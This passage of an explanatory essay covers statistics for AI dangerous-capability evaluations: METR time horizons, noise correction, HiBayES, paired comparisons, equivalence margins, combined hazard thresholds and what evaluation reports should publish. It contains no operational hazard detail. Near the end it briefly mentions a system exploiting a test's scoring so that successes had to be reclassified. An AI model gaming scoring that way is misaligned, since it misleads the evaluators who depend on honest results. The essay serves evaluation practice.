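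METR's note describes two attempts to measure the effect. The first caps every human time at eight hours, which lowers the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%. The cap corrects some probable overestimates, but not those below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

The second method, simulation-extrapolation or SIMEX, works backwards from added noise:

1. Estimate how large the errors in the recorded times already are.
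2. Add further random errors of various sizes, creating 200 altered datasets at each size.
3. Refit the success curve to each dataset and record how the horizon changes as the errors grow.
4. Extend that trend in the other direction, to the point where the errors would be zero.

For Claude Opus 4.6, SIMEX lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raises the 80% horizon by 9%. These figures are very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry's rough estimate is a reduction of about 30% for the strongest systems, but he cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

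With a shared slope, SIMEX lowers Barry's estimate of the 50% horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. This suggests that errors in the human times inflate the original figure mainly by flattening the system's own slope. The two corrections therefore overlap. On its own, sharing the slope lowers the estimate by about 30% and SIMEX by 36%, so applying both would give about 5.4 hours instead of 7.9 if their effects were independent. Other choices of curve also matter less after the noise correction, since all four methods in Barry's comparison then give between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

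SIMEX depends on assumptions about the errors in the recorded human times. Barry treated these errors as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and found that this fitted reasonably well. Korenblit refitted the time-horizon data with a Bayesian model and found that the human times have more extreme values than a lognormal distribution would predict. A distribution with heavier tails predicted the times much better in cross-validation. A few recorded times may therefore be wrong by much more than Barry's simulations allowed.

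### What the bootstrap captures

Each of METR's bootstrap samples gives a new pair of values for h and b. A sample that omits most of the long tasks a system failed will usually give it a longer horizon. The pairs preserve the correlation between slope and horizon, so the published interval for the horizon already includes uncertainty about the slope, much as it would with integration. This helps explain why the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is as high as 66 hours.

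Resampling cannot correct a mistake that affects every refit. The penalty flattened the curve in each bootstrap sample as well as in the original fit, so the whole interval moved. A curve of the wrong shape has the same effect. The alternatives Barry considered reasonable generally gave horizons inside the published intervals, but mainly because the intervals are so wide.

The bootstrap also uses the same recorded human time whenever it draws a task. Independent errors in these times partly cancel across tasks, which helps explain why the intervals widened only modestly when ErnestScribbler included such errors. But wider intervals do not undo the upward shift that SIMEX suggests, and errors in the same direction do not cancel. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, all horizons would move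 by a factor of 2.3, which is more than any of Barry's alternative curves moves them.

### Bayesian analyses published since

Several people have analysed METR's data with Bayesian models, mostly in informal posts. The most complete published analysis is Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. It samples the abilities of AI systems, the difficulties of tasks and the slopes together, so its horizon estimates include uncertainty about all three. Because Moss assigns slopes to tasks instead of AI systems, a new system does not add a poorly determined slope.

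His model still treats the human times as known, which he warns makes its intervals too narrow. He also did not test other priors, because he expected them to matter little with so much data. METR's experience with the penalty is a good reason to check, since a large dataset can still constrain one system's slope only weakly.

Barry has built another Bayesian version and posted some results, but he said in the same discussion that he was still writing it up. Unlike Moss's model, Korenblit's refit treats each recorded human time as a noisy measurement of an unknown true time. Of the more formal reanalyses, Nguyen and Fithian's uses maximum likelihood and Zhao's uses regressions, so neither is Bayesian. METR's own horizons for these 228 tasks still come from the two-parameter fit and the bootstrap.

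## Comparing AI systems and combining hazards

Joint posterior draws of a slope and a horizon describe one AI system. Evaluators often have to compare two systems, for example to decide whether a new release is capable enough to need a new safety assessment. They may also want the probability that a single system has crossed at least one of several danger thresholds. Both the comparison and the probability depend on how the errors in different estimates are related, which separate intervals don't show.

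### The uncertainty in a difference

Suppose the success rates of systems A and B have posterior means of 0.45 and 0.60, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the posteriors are normal, the 95% intervals run from 0.25 to 0.65 and from 0.40 to 0.80. These intervals overlap so much that a reader could easily conclude the evaluation cannot distinguish the systems.

Whether B is better depends on the difference between the rates. Write e_A and e_B for the amounts by which the true rates differ from their posterior means. The variance of the difference is the average of (e_B − e_A)², and multiplying out the square gives

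$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta_B - \theta_A \mid y) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B \mid y)$$

The covariance equals ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between the two rates in the joint posterior. It is positive if B tends to be better than its estimate when A is better than its own.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | 95% interval for the difference | Probability that B is better |
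|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | −0.13 to 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.99 |

The separate intervals for A and B are the same in both rows.

Errors are usually positively correlated when both systems attempt the same tasks. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy tasks, both scores come out too high, and most of that error cancels in the subtraction. For N shared tasks with K runs each, the squared standard error of the difference is

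$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_A + V_B - 2C + \frac{W_A + W_B}{K}\right)$$

As before, V is the variance of a system's success probability between tasks, and W measures its inconsistency on a single task. C is the covariance between the two systems' success probabilities across tasks. The next table uses the earlier values for V and W (1/6 and 1/12), 30 tasks, and an assumed correlation of 0.9 between the systems' success probabilities. The entries are the half-widths of approximate 95% intervals:

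| Runs per task | One system | Difference, same tasks | Difference, separate task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 18 points | ± 16 points | ± 25 points |
| 6 | ± 15 points | ± 9 points | ± 22 points |
| 60 | ± 15 points | ± 7 points | ± 21 points |

Extra runs help a lot with a comparison on shared tasks, because noise between runs is most of what remains once the tasks cancel.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general, because they add precision without requiring more data. The gain varies. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open AI systems on the same 1,497 questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3, which implies a correlation a little under 0.4. Achieving the same precision without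 pairing would take at least 50% more questions. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) compared automated judges that scored the same outputs. The standard error was typically 45% of its value under independence, which is almost exactly the reduction that a correlation of 0.8 would produce.

Pairing works only if the analysis keeps track of individual questions. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a regression with a term for each subject area but none for each question, and its standard error was close to the unpaired one. Individual results can also change how one reads the average, because the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks or from two systems that solve different subsets (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

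### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built a general Bayesian method for analysing evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with three examples, each a hierarchical regression like the earlier model of skill areas.

Their simplest example concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from 2024, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. For area k, let y_k be the number of correct answers out of n_k. The regression is

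$$y_k \sim \text{Binomial}(n_k, p_k), \qquad \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = c_k, \qquad c_k \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

The overall level μ is the sum of two normal terms, which helps the sampler. Their combined prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits, so it covers success rates from roughly 10% to 90%. The spread between areas, τ, has a half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 0.1.

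The posterior mean was 47% for coding (95% highest-density interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions gives about 78%, because most were reasoning questions. HiBayES instead puts overall performance midway between the two areas, with an interval wide enough to cover both.

Luettgau and colleagues contrast this with a paired t-test, which would require them to pad or discard data because the areas have different numbers of questions. The contrast is a little unfair, because coding questions have no natural partners among the reasoning questions and an ordinary two-sample test can handle unequal numbers.

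Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative", but their prior on τ is much stronger. It implies that two areas typically differ by about 0.14 logits, or 3.5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. The actual gap was about 1.8 logits. Thousands of questions outweighed the prior, but a small evaluation would not. If a system solved 8 of 10 coding tasks and 2 of 10 reasoning tasks, this regression would estimate its success rates at about 51% and 49%. With a prior scale of 1 instead of 0.1, the estimates would be about 70% and 30%. Integrating over τ avoids the infinite peak of the joint mode, but a narrow prior can still hide a strong skill area. They advise analysts to simulate data from their priors before fitting, which should expose the problem.

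The next example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The regression has levels for systems, areas within systems and benchmarks within areas, and the spread at each level has the same half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, with an interval of 47% to 53% against 34% to 40%. It also did better on BoolQ, a reading test, with 80% to 83% against 75% to 78%. Ordinary t-tests found the same differences. Both systems answered the same questions, but the regression uses only the total number of correct answers on each benchmark, so it cannot benefit from pairing the answers by question.

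### The low-data agent example

HiBayES is most useful for agentic evaluations, in which a system works through a task in many steps. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues tested four systems on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten attempts per task. They varied how much reasoning two of the systems, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, did before answering. The regression for system i on task j is

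$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i + e_d + g_{id}\,r + u_j$$

Here a is the system's ability, e is the effect of difficulty level d, r is the reasoning effort, g is the benefit of more effort, and u is the task's own effect. The prior for each g is centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 1 logit. The spread of the task effects has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5. Because u is the same for all four systems, this regression does account for the fact that they attempted the same tasks.

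The systems tended to pass a task every time or fail it every time. Luettgau and colleagues therefore drew the actual success probability from a beta distribution centred on p, as Nguyen and Fithian did for repeated runs in METR's data. This version scored better than a plain binomial one and one that left out reasoning effort on an information criterion, which estimates how well a regression would predict new data. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but the interval for the effect on hard tasks included zero.

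The intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 also included zero, for a different reason. The evaluators never varied the reasoning effort of these systems, so the data contain no information about its effect. The prior alone gives an interval from about −2 to 2 logits.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) later applied HiBayES to a test of a dangerous capability, in which two systems attempted two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and InterCode CTF. A beta-binomial regression again fitted best, and adding another level to the hierarchy made the fit slightly worse. One system did worse at higher temperatures, which make outputs more random, while the other was unaffected. The choice of challenge set had the largest effect on success.

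### What overlapping intervals can establish

Luettgau and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two systems by their 95% highest-density intervals. If the intervals are separate, the systems perform differently. If they partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the systems perform equivalently.

The rule for separate intervals is sound, at least for normal posteriors. The standard deviation of the difference is at most σ_A + σ_B, whatever the correlation. If the intervals are separate, the gap is more than 1.96 times this sum, so the probability that the higher system is better is at least 97.5%. However, the gap may still be too small to matter, and Luettgau and colleagues themselves make this complaint about t-tests on large datasets.

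A comparison between two systems is often conclusive even when their intervals partly overlap. In the example of A and B, the intervals share the range from 0.40 to 0.65, but with a correlation of 0.8, the probability that B is better is 99%.

The rule for equivalence is the most dangerous part. Suppose an older system solved 200 of 1,000 tasks and developers considered it safe to release. A new system has attempted only ten tasks of the same kind and solved three. With uniform priors, the older system's interval runs from about 18% to 23%, and the new system's from about 10% to 60%. The older system's interval lies inside the new one's, so the two count as equivalent under the rule. But the posterior gives an 84% probability that the new system is better and a 57% probability that its success rate is more than ten percentage points higher.

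The containment happened because the evaluators had hardly tested the new system. Running fewer tasks would widen its interval and make a finding of equivalence more likely, which gives a developer an incentive to test less. The GAIA example has the same problem, since an interval from −2 to 2 logits that comes entirely from the prior would contain most reasonable estimates of another system's benefit from reasoning.

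The rule can also miss equivalence when the data are good. If two systems answer 80.0% and 80.6% of 10,000 questions correctly, their intervals have almost the same width, so neither contains the other and the result is "inconclusive". Yet even if the errors are independent, the probability that the true rates are within two percentage points of each other is about 99%.

### A stated margin of equivalence

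Two systems almost never have exactly the same success rate, so a claim of equivalence needs a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter. The posterior then gives the probability of equivalence directly:

$$P(|\theta_B - \theta_A| < \delta \mid y)$$

With joint posterior draws, the analyst subtracts one rate from the other in each draw and calculates the share of differences smaller than δ. For the older and newer systems above, the probability of a difference under five percentage points is about 22%. For the two systems with 10,000 questions each, it is practically 100%.

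A developer who wants to reuse an old safety assessment only needs to check whether the new system is more capable, since a less capable successor raises no new concern. The relevant probability is P(θ_new < θ_old + δ). With a margin δ of ten percentage points, it is about 43% for the new system that solved three of ten tasks, which is far too low to justify skipping a new assessment.

The main weakness of this method is that evaluators have to choose the margin δ, and a large δ can make almost any pair of systems count as equivalent. They should choose it before they see the results. The margin also needs a suitable scale. A rise from 60% to 65% matters little, but a rise from 1% to 6%, also five percentage points, makes success six times as likely. For rare capabilities, a margin on the ratio of the success rates or on the log odds makes more sense.

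Without an equivalence margin, even tiny observed differences do not establish equivalence. In the comparisons that *Scoring What Matters* highlights, the automated judges differed by at most 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. Some of the intervals for these differences still excluded zero, and the paper does not call the judges equivalent.

### Several thresholds at once

Safety policies usually cover several hazards, and crossing any one threshold may be enough to require new safeguards. Suppose an evaluation gives each of five dangerous capabilities a 20% exceedance probability. If the five are independent, the probability that at least one exceeds its threshold is

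$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If the capabilities move together perfectly, either all five exceed their thresholds or none does, and the probability is 20%. The five separate figures do not reveal which situation applies. The next table gives intermediate cases, assuming a joint normal posterior with the same correlation between every pair of capabilities:

| Correlation | At least one exceeds | All five exceed |
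|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

In every row, the expected number of crossed thresholds is one, but the risks differ. If the correlations are positive, assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one crossing and greatly understates the chance that a system has all five capabilities, which matters if an attack needs them together. Negative correlations reverse both errors. In the extreme case, where no two capabilities can exceed their thresholds together, the chance of at least one crossing is 100%.

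False alarms accumulate by the same arithmetic when many systems are compared. Four systems make six pairs. If all four are equally good and each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. Each system appears in three pairs, so the tests are not independent, and Mandujano Reyes found a rate of 19% in simulations. In the real comparison of six systems, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only three still did after correction for multiple comparisons.

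For hazards, the analyst can use the joint posterior to estimate the probability that at least one capability is over its limit, without assuming equal correlations. The estimate is the share of draws in which this happens.

### Why capability profiles are correlated

Uncertainty about general ability is one source of positive correlation. A system that turns out to be better at planning than its evaluators thought may also be better at hacking, fraud and laboratory work. Tests of different hazards also require some of the same skills, which makes it hard to attribute a success to any one skill.

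Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, had this problem when they tried to measure 18 separate cognitive skills, including working memory and spatial reasoning. Two AI systems rated how much of each skill a question demands, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two skills because the raters did not agree on them. Hard questions tended to demand many of the remaining skills at once, so the researchers merged skills with similar patterns of demand, leaving eight. Even then, nearly all of the 19,535 questions demanded language, factual knowledge and the ability to integrate information.

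Their statistical model compares a system's capability c_k on skill k with the demand D_jk that question j makes on it. It then combines the margins for all K_j skills the question requires:

$$m_{jk} = c_k - D_{jk}, \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha - \log\left(\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_k e^{-m_{jk}}\right)$$

The sum gives most weight to the smallest margin, so the weakest required skill acts as a bottleneck, though other skills can partly compensate. The intercept α makes the overall level ambiguous in the same way as in the Rasch model.

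Prunty and colleagues measured the effect with 20 simulated systems whose true capabilities they knew:

| | Separate intercept for each system | One shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true and estimated strengths and weaknesses | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of true and estimated overall level | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Average size of posterior correlations between skills | 0.50 | 0.13 |

With separate intercepts, the analysis could identify a system's relative strengths but not its overall capability. A shared intercept solved this problem in simulation, but the simulated systems followed the model exactly, so the test does not establish that real systems share an intercept. Sharing the intercept also did not remove every correlation. When Prunty and colleagues profiled six real systems from Google and OpenAI, the skill of keeping track of objects had a posterior correlation with at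 least one other skill that averaged 0.73 in absolute value across the systems.

These figures give the size of the correlations but not their sign, which matters for combined hazards. Uncertainty about the overall level makes the skill estimates rise and fall together, which lowers the chance that at least one threshold is crossed. Overlapping demands often have the opposite effect. If two skills together explain a success, a higher estimate for one leaves less for the other to explain, so the two estimates tend to be negatively correlated.

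Prunty and colleagues keep these relationships when they score systems for workplace tasks. For each posterior draw, they calculate a weighted average of the skills that a task needs, and they then summarise the resulting scores. They lose some information by merging skills, because they give every skill in a merged group the same capability, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 1 within the group. This assumption may be harmless in a ranking of office tasks, but in a safety analysis it could hide one dangerous skill among several ordinary ones.

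### Evaluation results as inputs to risk models

A risk model estimates the harm that could follow from a capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models for different kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker each year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each necessary step.

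They connect these factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. The network starts from results on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts estimated each factor for an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

An analyst can enter a benchmark result into the network as a fixed value or as a distribution. Murray and colleagues fix both results in their published scenarios, either at the best level AI systems had reached in late 2025 or at a level where they solve every task. If an analyst enters a separate distribution for each result, the network treats the results as independent because no arrow connects them.

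This can substantially change the estimated risk. Suppose an attack has two steps that depend on different skills. For each step, the evaluations leave a 50% chance that the success rate is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 70%. If the two skills are independent, the attack succeeds 16% of the time on average. If a system strong in one skill is always strong in the other, it succeeds 25% of the time. In general,

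$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

so separate distributions for X and Y do not determine the average of their product. Joint draws do. The analyst takes one draw of all the evaluation results, runs the risk model with those values, and repeats this for the other draws.

Murray and colleagues apply this principle by taking every factor in a given simulation from the same expert. An expert who expects AI to help with one step of an attack may expect it to help with others too, and drawing the factors from different experts would lose that correlation.

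They also explain that experts find the most likely value, or mode, easier to state than the mean, but that aggregating modes across experts and factors is "statistically unsound" because the result does not meaningfully summarize total risk. They therefore fit a whole distribution to each expert's best guess and range. For unbounded quantities, they use a distribution with lower limit a, mode m and upper limit b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If both the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker have a mode of 10 and limits of 0 and 100, each mean is about 23. Multiplying the modes gives 100 attempts a year, while the expected number is about 540 even if the two factors are independent.

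The numbers in these risk models are still rough, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions yet. Their network can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not how success at one step changes the chance of success at any other.

That limits how such a network could be used in a risk threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing fixed capability cut-offs with Bayesian networks that developers update as evidence arrives. It also proposes reasoning backwards from a crossed threshold to the capabilities most likely to have caused it. This requires realistic dependencies throughout the network, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that experts disagree. Joint posterior draws already contain the dependencies between evaluators'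 own test results, so evaluators can at least supply those.

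## What an evaluation report should publish

Risk modellers can use joint posterior draws only if evaluators publish them. Most readers of an evaluation get only a headline figure, often with an interval, and a judgement about whether the system has crossed a threshold.

### METR's published horizons

In December 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is about 11 times the lower one. METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, which has allowed outsiders to reanalyse its results in detail.

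Publishing the interval did not stop people from reading too much into the estimate. In a note on the method's limitations, one of the original METR paper's main authors complains that many people overstate its precision, and admits to having "no idea" whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between systems are a little more precise because the systems' results are correlated, but the note's author still sees little sense in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

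The format probably contributes to the problem, because an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes looks accurate to the minute. "About 5 hours (95% interval 2 to 20)" would give readers nearly as much information and be harder to misread.

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. The warning should apply to the ends of intervals as well as to the estimates. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is far below 16 hours, but its upper limit is above. An upper limit that high means only that the tasks cannot rule out a very long horizon. If the estimate itself is above 16 hours, it would be clearer to publish the lower limit and say that the tasks are too short to give an upper one.

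METR publishes a time horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, so a missing result is not evidence that a system is weak. METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent systems without a time horizon.

### Thresholds stated in words

Developers report most dangerous-capability tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new release. Anthropic's cards from the second half of 2026 compare each system with thresholds that Anthropic defines in words. One threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a system could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes, with some uncertainty,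 that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold.

A threshold like this has no number attached, so nobody can calculate the probability that a system exceeds it until someone decides which measurable result would count as crossing it. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence notes that judging whether a system has crossed the threshold depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations tend to be small, so the choice of summary matters a lot.

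In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relies partly on comparisons with other models. It judges Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable general-access system, and comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and development. Reusing earlier work this way is sensible, but a report should also publish the margin used for each comparison and the probability that the difference in capability falls within it.

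Anthropic also expresses its uncertainty in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses section headings that rate various kinds of hidden misalignment "very unlikely", "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". In the September card, Anthropic raises its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents. Readers cannot tell from those words whether Anthropic's central estimate rose or only the range around it widened.

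The tests behind such judgements produce numbers. A summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, reports a trial in which people planned virology work with help from an AI system. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader can't weigh that difference without knowing how many people took part and how much their results varied. Relating it to a threshold also requires knowing how many failures would still allow the work to succeed.

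### A randomised trial in laboratory biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of this kind, is an example of fuller reporting. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI systems. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

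The ratio of these two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues say the trial was too small. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

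To get more from the data, they fitted Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks in the study. They labelled this analysis as post hoc, compared four models, and chose one by cross-validation:

| Quantity | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed rates | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | not applicable |
| Core sequence, Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
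| A "typical" new task, Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The first two rows concern the same outcome but suggest opposite conclusions. Because Hong and colleagues published the counts, anyone can check how much the result depends on the model. With uniform priors and only the nine successes on the core sequence, the probability that AI helps is about 37%. The model raises it to 78% by using the individual tasks, since the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who saw only one would be misled about the evidence.

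The "typical" figure is a prediction for new participants and new tasks, so it describes a random task rather than one of median difficulty. It generalises from only five tasks. With so few, the prior on how much the effect of AI varies between tasks could affect the figure, but the methods section describes the priors only as "weakly informative". The public code should let others test this effect.

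A safety team would also want to know how likely AI is to help a lot, which is more important than whether it helps at all. The paper does not highlight this probability, but if the posterior for a new task is roughly lognormal, the published interval implies about a 13% probability that AI at least doubles the success rate.

### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, for organisations that test AI systems with automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

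According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid overgeneralising by qualifying their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives more detail on the reporting practices. As in AI 800-3, NIST separates variation between runs from variation between questions. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment.

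The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They tested 14 AI systems in more than 500 benchmark runs and argue that an average score hides important differences. One system may always fail the same tasks, while another with the same average fails different tasks each time. They therefore want reports to include the variation between runs on each task, the worst outcomes, and the distribution of failure severity.

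A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

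### The quantity, the model and the counts

A report on a dangerous capability should begin by defining the quantity it estimates. "Success rate" is too vague unless the report also states which tasks it covers, whether it refers to those tasks or to new ones like them, how many attempts the system gets, and what tools it has. NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy addresses only whether the rate refers to the tested tasks or to similar new ones. The number of attempts also matters, because a 20% chance of success on one attempt and a 20% chance of at least one success in ten attempts describe very different systems.

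If the safety threshold is stated in words, the evaluators should name the measurable quantity that stands in for it and the value that would count as crossing it. Naming both lets readers see and challenge a judgement on which people may reasonably disagree.

The report should then describe the statistical model and the priors in enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis. Calling a prior "weakly informative" is not enough. HiBayES showed that a prior described in mild terms can almost erase the difference between two skill areas in a small test, and METR's unintended prior on the slope changed some horizons by up to 20%.

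Evaluators should also publish the number of successes and attempts for each task, or for each group of tasks if there are too many tasks or the details are sensitive. These counts are the most valuable item on the list because readers can use them to recompute almost everything else. For example, readers can choose a different prior or check whether repeated runs are correlated.

The counts should include any results that the evaluators excluded or changed. For example, readers should know if reviewers changed ten successes to failures because the system had exploited the scoring. This matters because a system that cheats on a test might still be able to do the task.

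### The median, the interval and the exceedance probability

Evaluators should use the median of the marginal posterior as the headline estimate. The median accounts for uncertainty in the nuisance parameters and, unlike a mode or a mean, gives the same answer whether the analyst works in hours or in the logarithm of hours. It is also easy to explain, since the true value is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean is better for calculating expected harm, and the report can add it where readers need it.

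A report should publish an interval with the median. An equal-tailed 95% interval is a good default because, like the median, it does not depend on the scale. If the system never succeeded, a one-sided upper limit is clearer. The report must state the interval's level and type. Epoch AI uses 90% intervals, METR uses 95%, and cosmologists often use 68%. For a normal posterior, a 68% interval is only about half as wide as a 95% one, so a reader who mistakes one for the other could think the evidence is much stronger or weaker than it is.

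Where a policy sets a threshold, the report should give the probability that the model's capability exceeds it, both before and after taking the test data into account. The threshold and the probability at which the developer will act must both be fixed before the test. Otherwise, the developer can decide afterward that almost any probability is acceptable.

### Draws, best-fit points and other analyses

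Evaluators who estimate several capabilities should publish the joint posterior draws, or at least a table of correlations. Readers need this information to calculate the probability that a system has crossed at least one of several thresholds, or that it is better than its predecessor. A table of correlations is enough if the posterior is close to normal. The draws are much better for skewed posteriors, which are common in small tests.

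The draws fit in a file of less than a megabyte. Hong and colleagues ran four chains of 2,000 iterations and discarded the first half of each, which left 4,000 draws, or 80,000 numbers for 20 capabilities.

A report can include the joint mode only if it labels it "best-fit point" and states the coordinates in which the analyst found it. The report should not use it as the estimate of a single capability. The joint mode gives a set of parameter values that fit together, so it is useful for plotting the fitted curve or checking the software. Some cosmology surveys print it in brackets after the mean, where a large gap between the two indicates that the shape of the posterior is affecting the result.

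The report should show how the main results change under other reasonable modelling choices. For a success rate estimated from a few attempts, the most useful check is to repeat the analysis with a second prior. For a time horizon, it is to fit a different curve or use the same slope for all systems. Using a shared slope lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 30%. One table with the median, interval and exceedance probability under two or three alternatives is usually enough. Evaluators should choose alternatives that experts might favour, whether or not they change the answer.

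### Limits that no interval covers

A credible interval assumes that the statistical model is right and that the test measured what the system can do. In a dangerous-capability test, the most important way these assumptions can fail is weak elicitation, when the evaluators don't draw out the system's full ability. They may have used poor prompts, given the system too little time, or left out a tool that an attacker would have. More attempts under the same conditions would then narrow the interval around the wrong value.

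Weak elicitation makes a system look less capable than it is, so it matters most when the result is reassuring. METR tries to reduce this problem by adjusting the software around each system on a separate set of tasks before the main test. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the system to analyse, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A report should describe the tools, budget and effort used for elicitation, so readers can judge how much more capability a determined attacker might draw out.

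Other limits can instead make the estimate too high. The test tasks may have been in the system's training data, or automatic scoring may accept work that would fail in practice. For each limit, the report should state whether it probably raises or lowers the estimate.

The report should also give the size of each source of error's effect on the estimate, where somebody has measured it. NIST's general guide to measurement uncertainty describes one way to organise these figures, an uncertainty budget, which starts from a list of the separate sources of error. Some entries for time horizons already exist. For example, METR's note estimates that using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the average task length by about 25%. If no comparable figure exists for elicitation, the report should list the effect as "unknown, probably upward" instead of leaving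 it out.

### A specimen report

A report on the two-stage task, with its ten attempts and its safeguard threshold of 0.2, could begin with one sentence: "We estimate that the system completes the whole task in 14% of attempts (95% credible interval 2% to 43%), and there is a 31% probability that the true rate is above our 20% threshold." The rest would fit in a table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
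| Quantity | Chance of completing both stages in one attempt at a new task of this kind, with the tools used in the test |
| Counts | Stage one: 3 successes in 5 attempts. Stage two: 1 success in 5, each starting from a completed first stage |
| Model | Independent attempts; the overall rate is the product of the two stage rates |
| Priors | Uniform on each stage rate |
| Median and equal-tailed 95% interval | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.43) |
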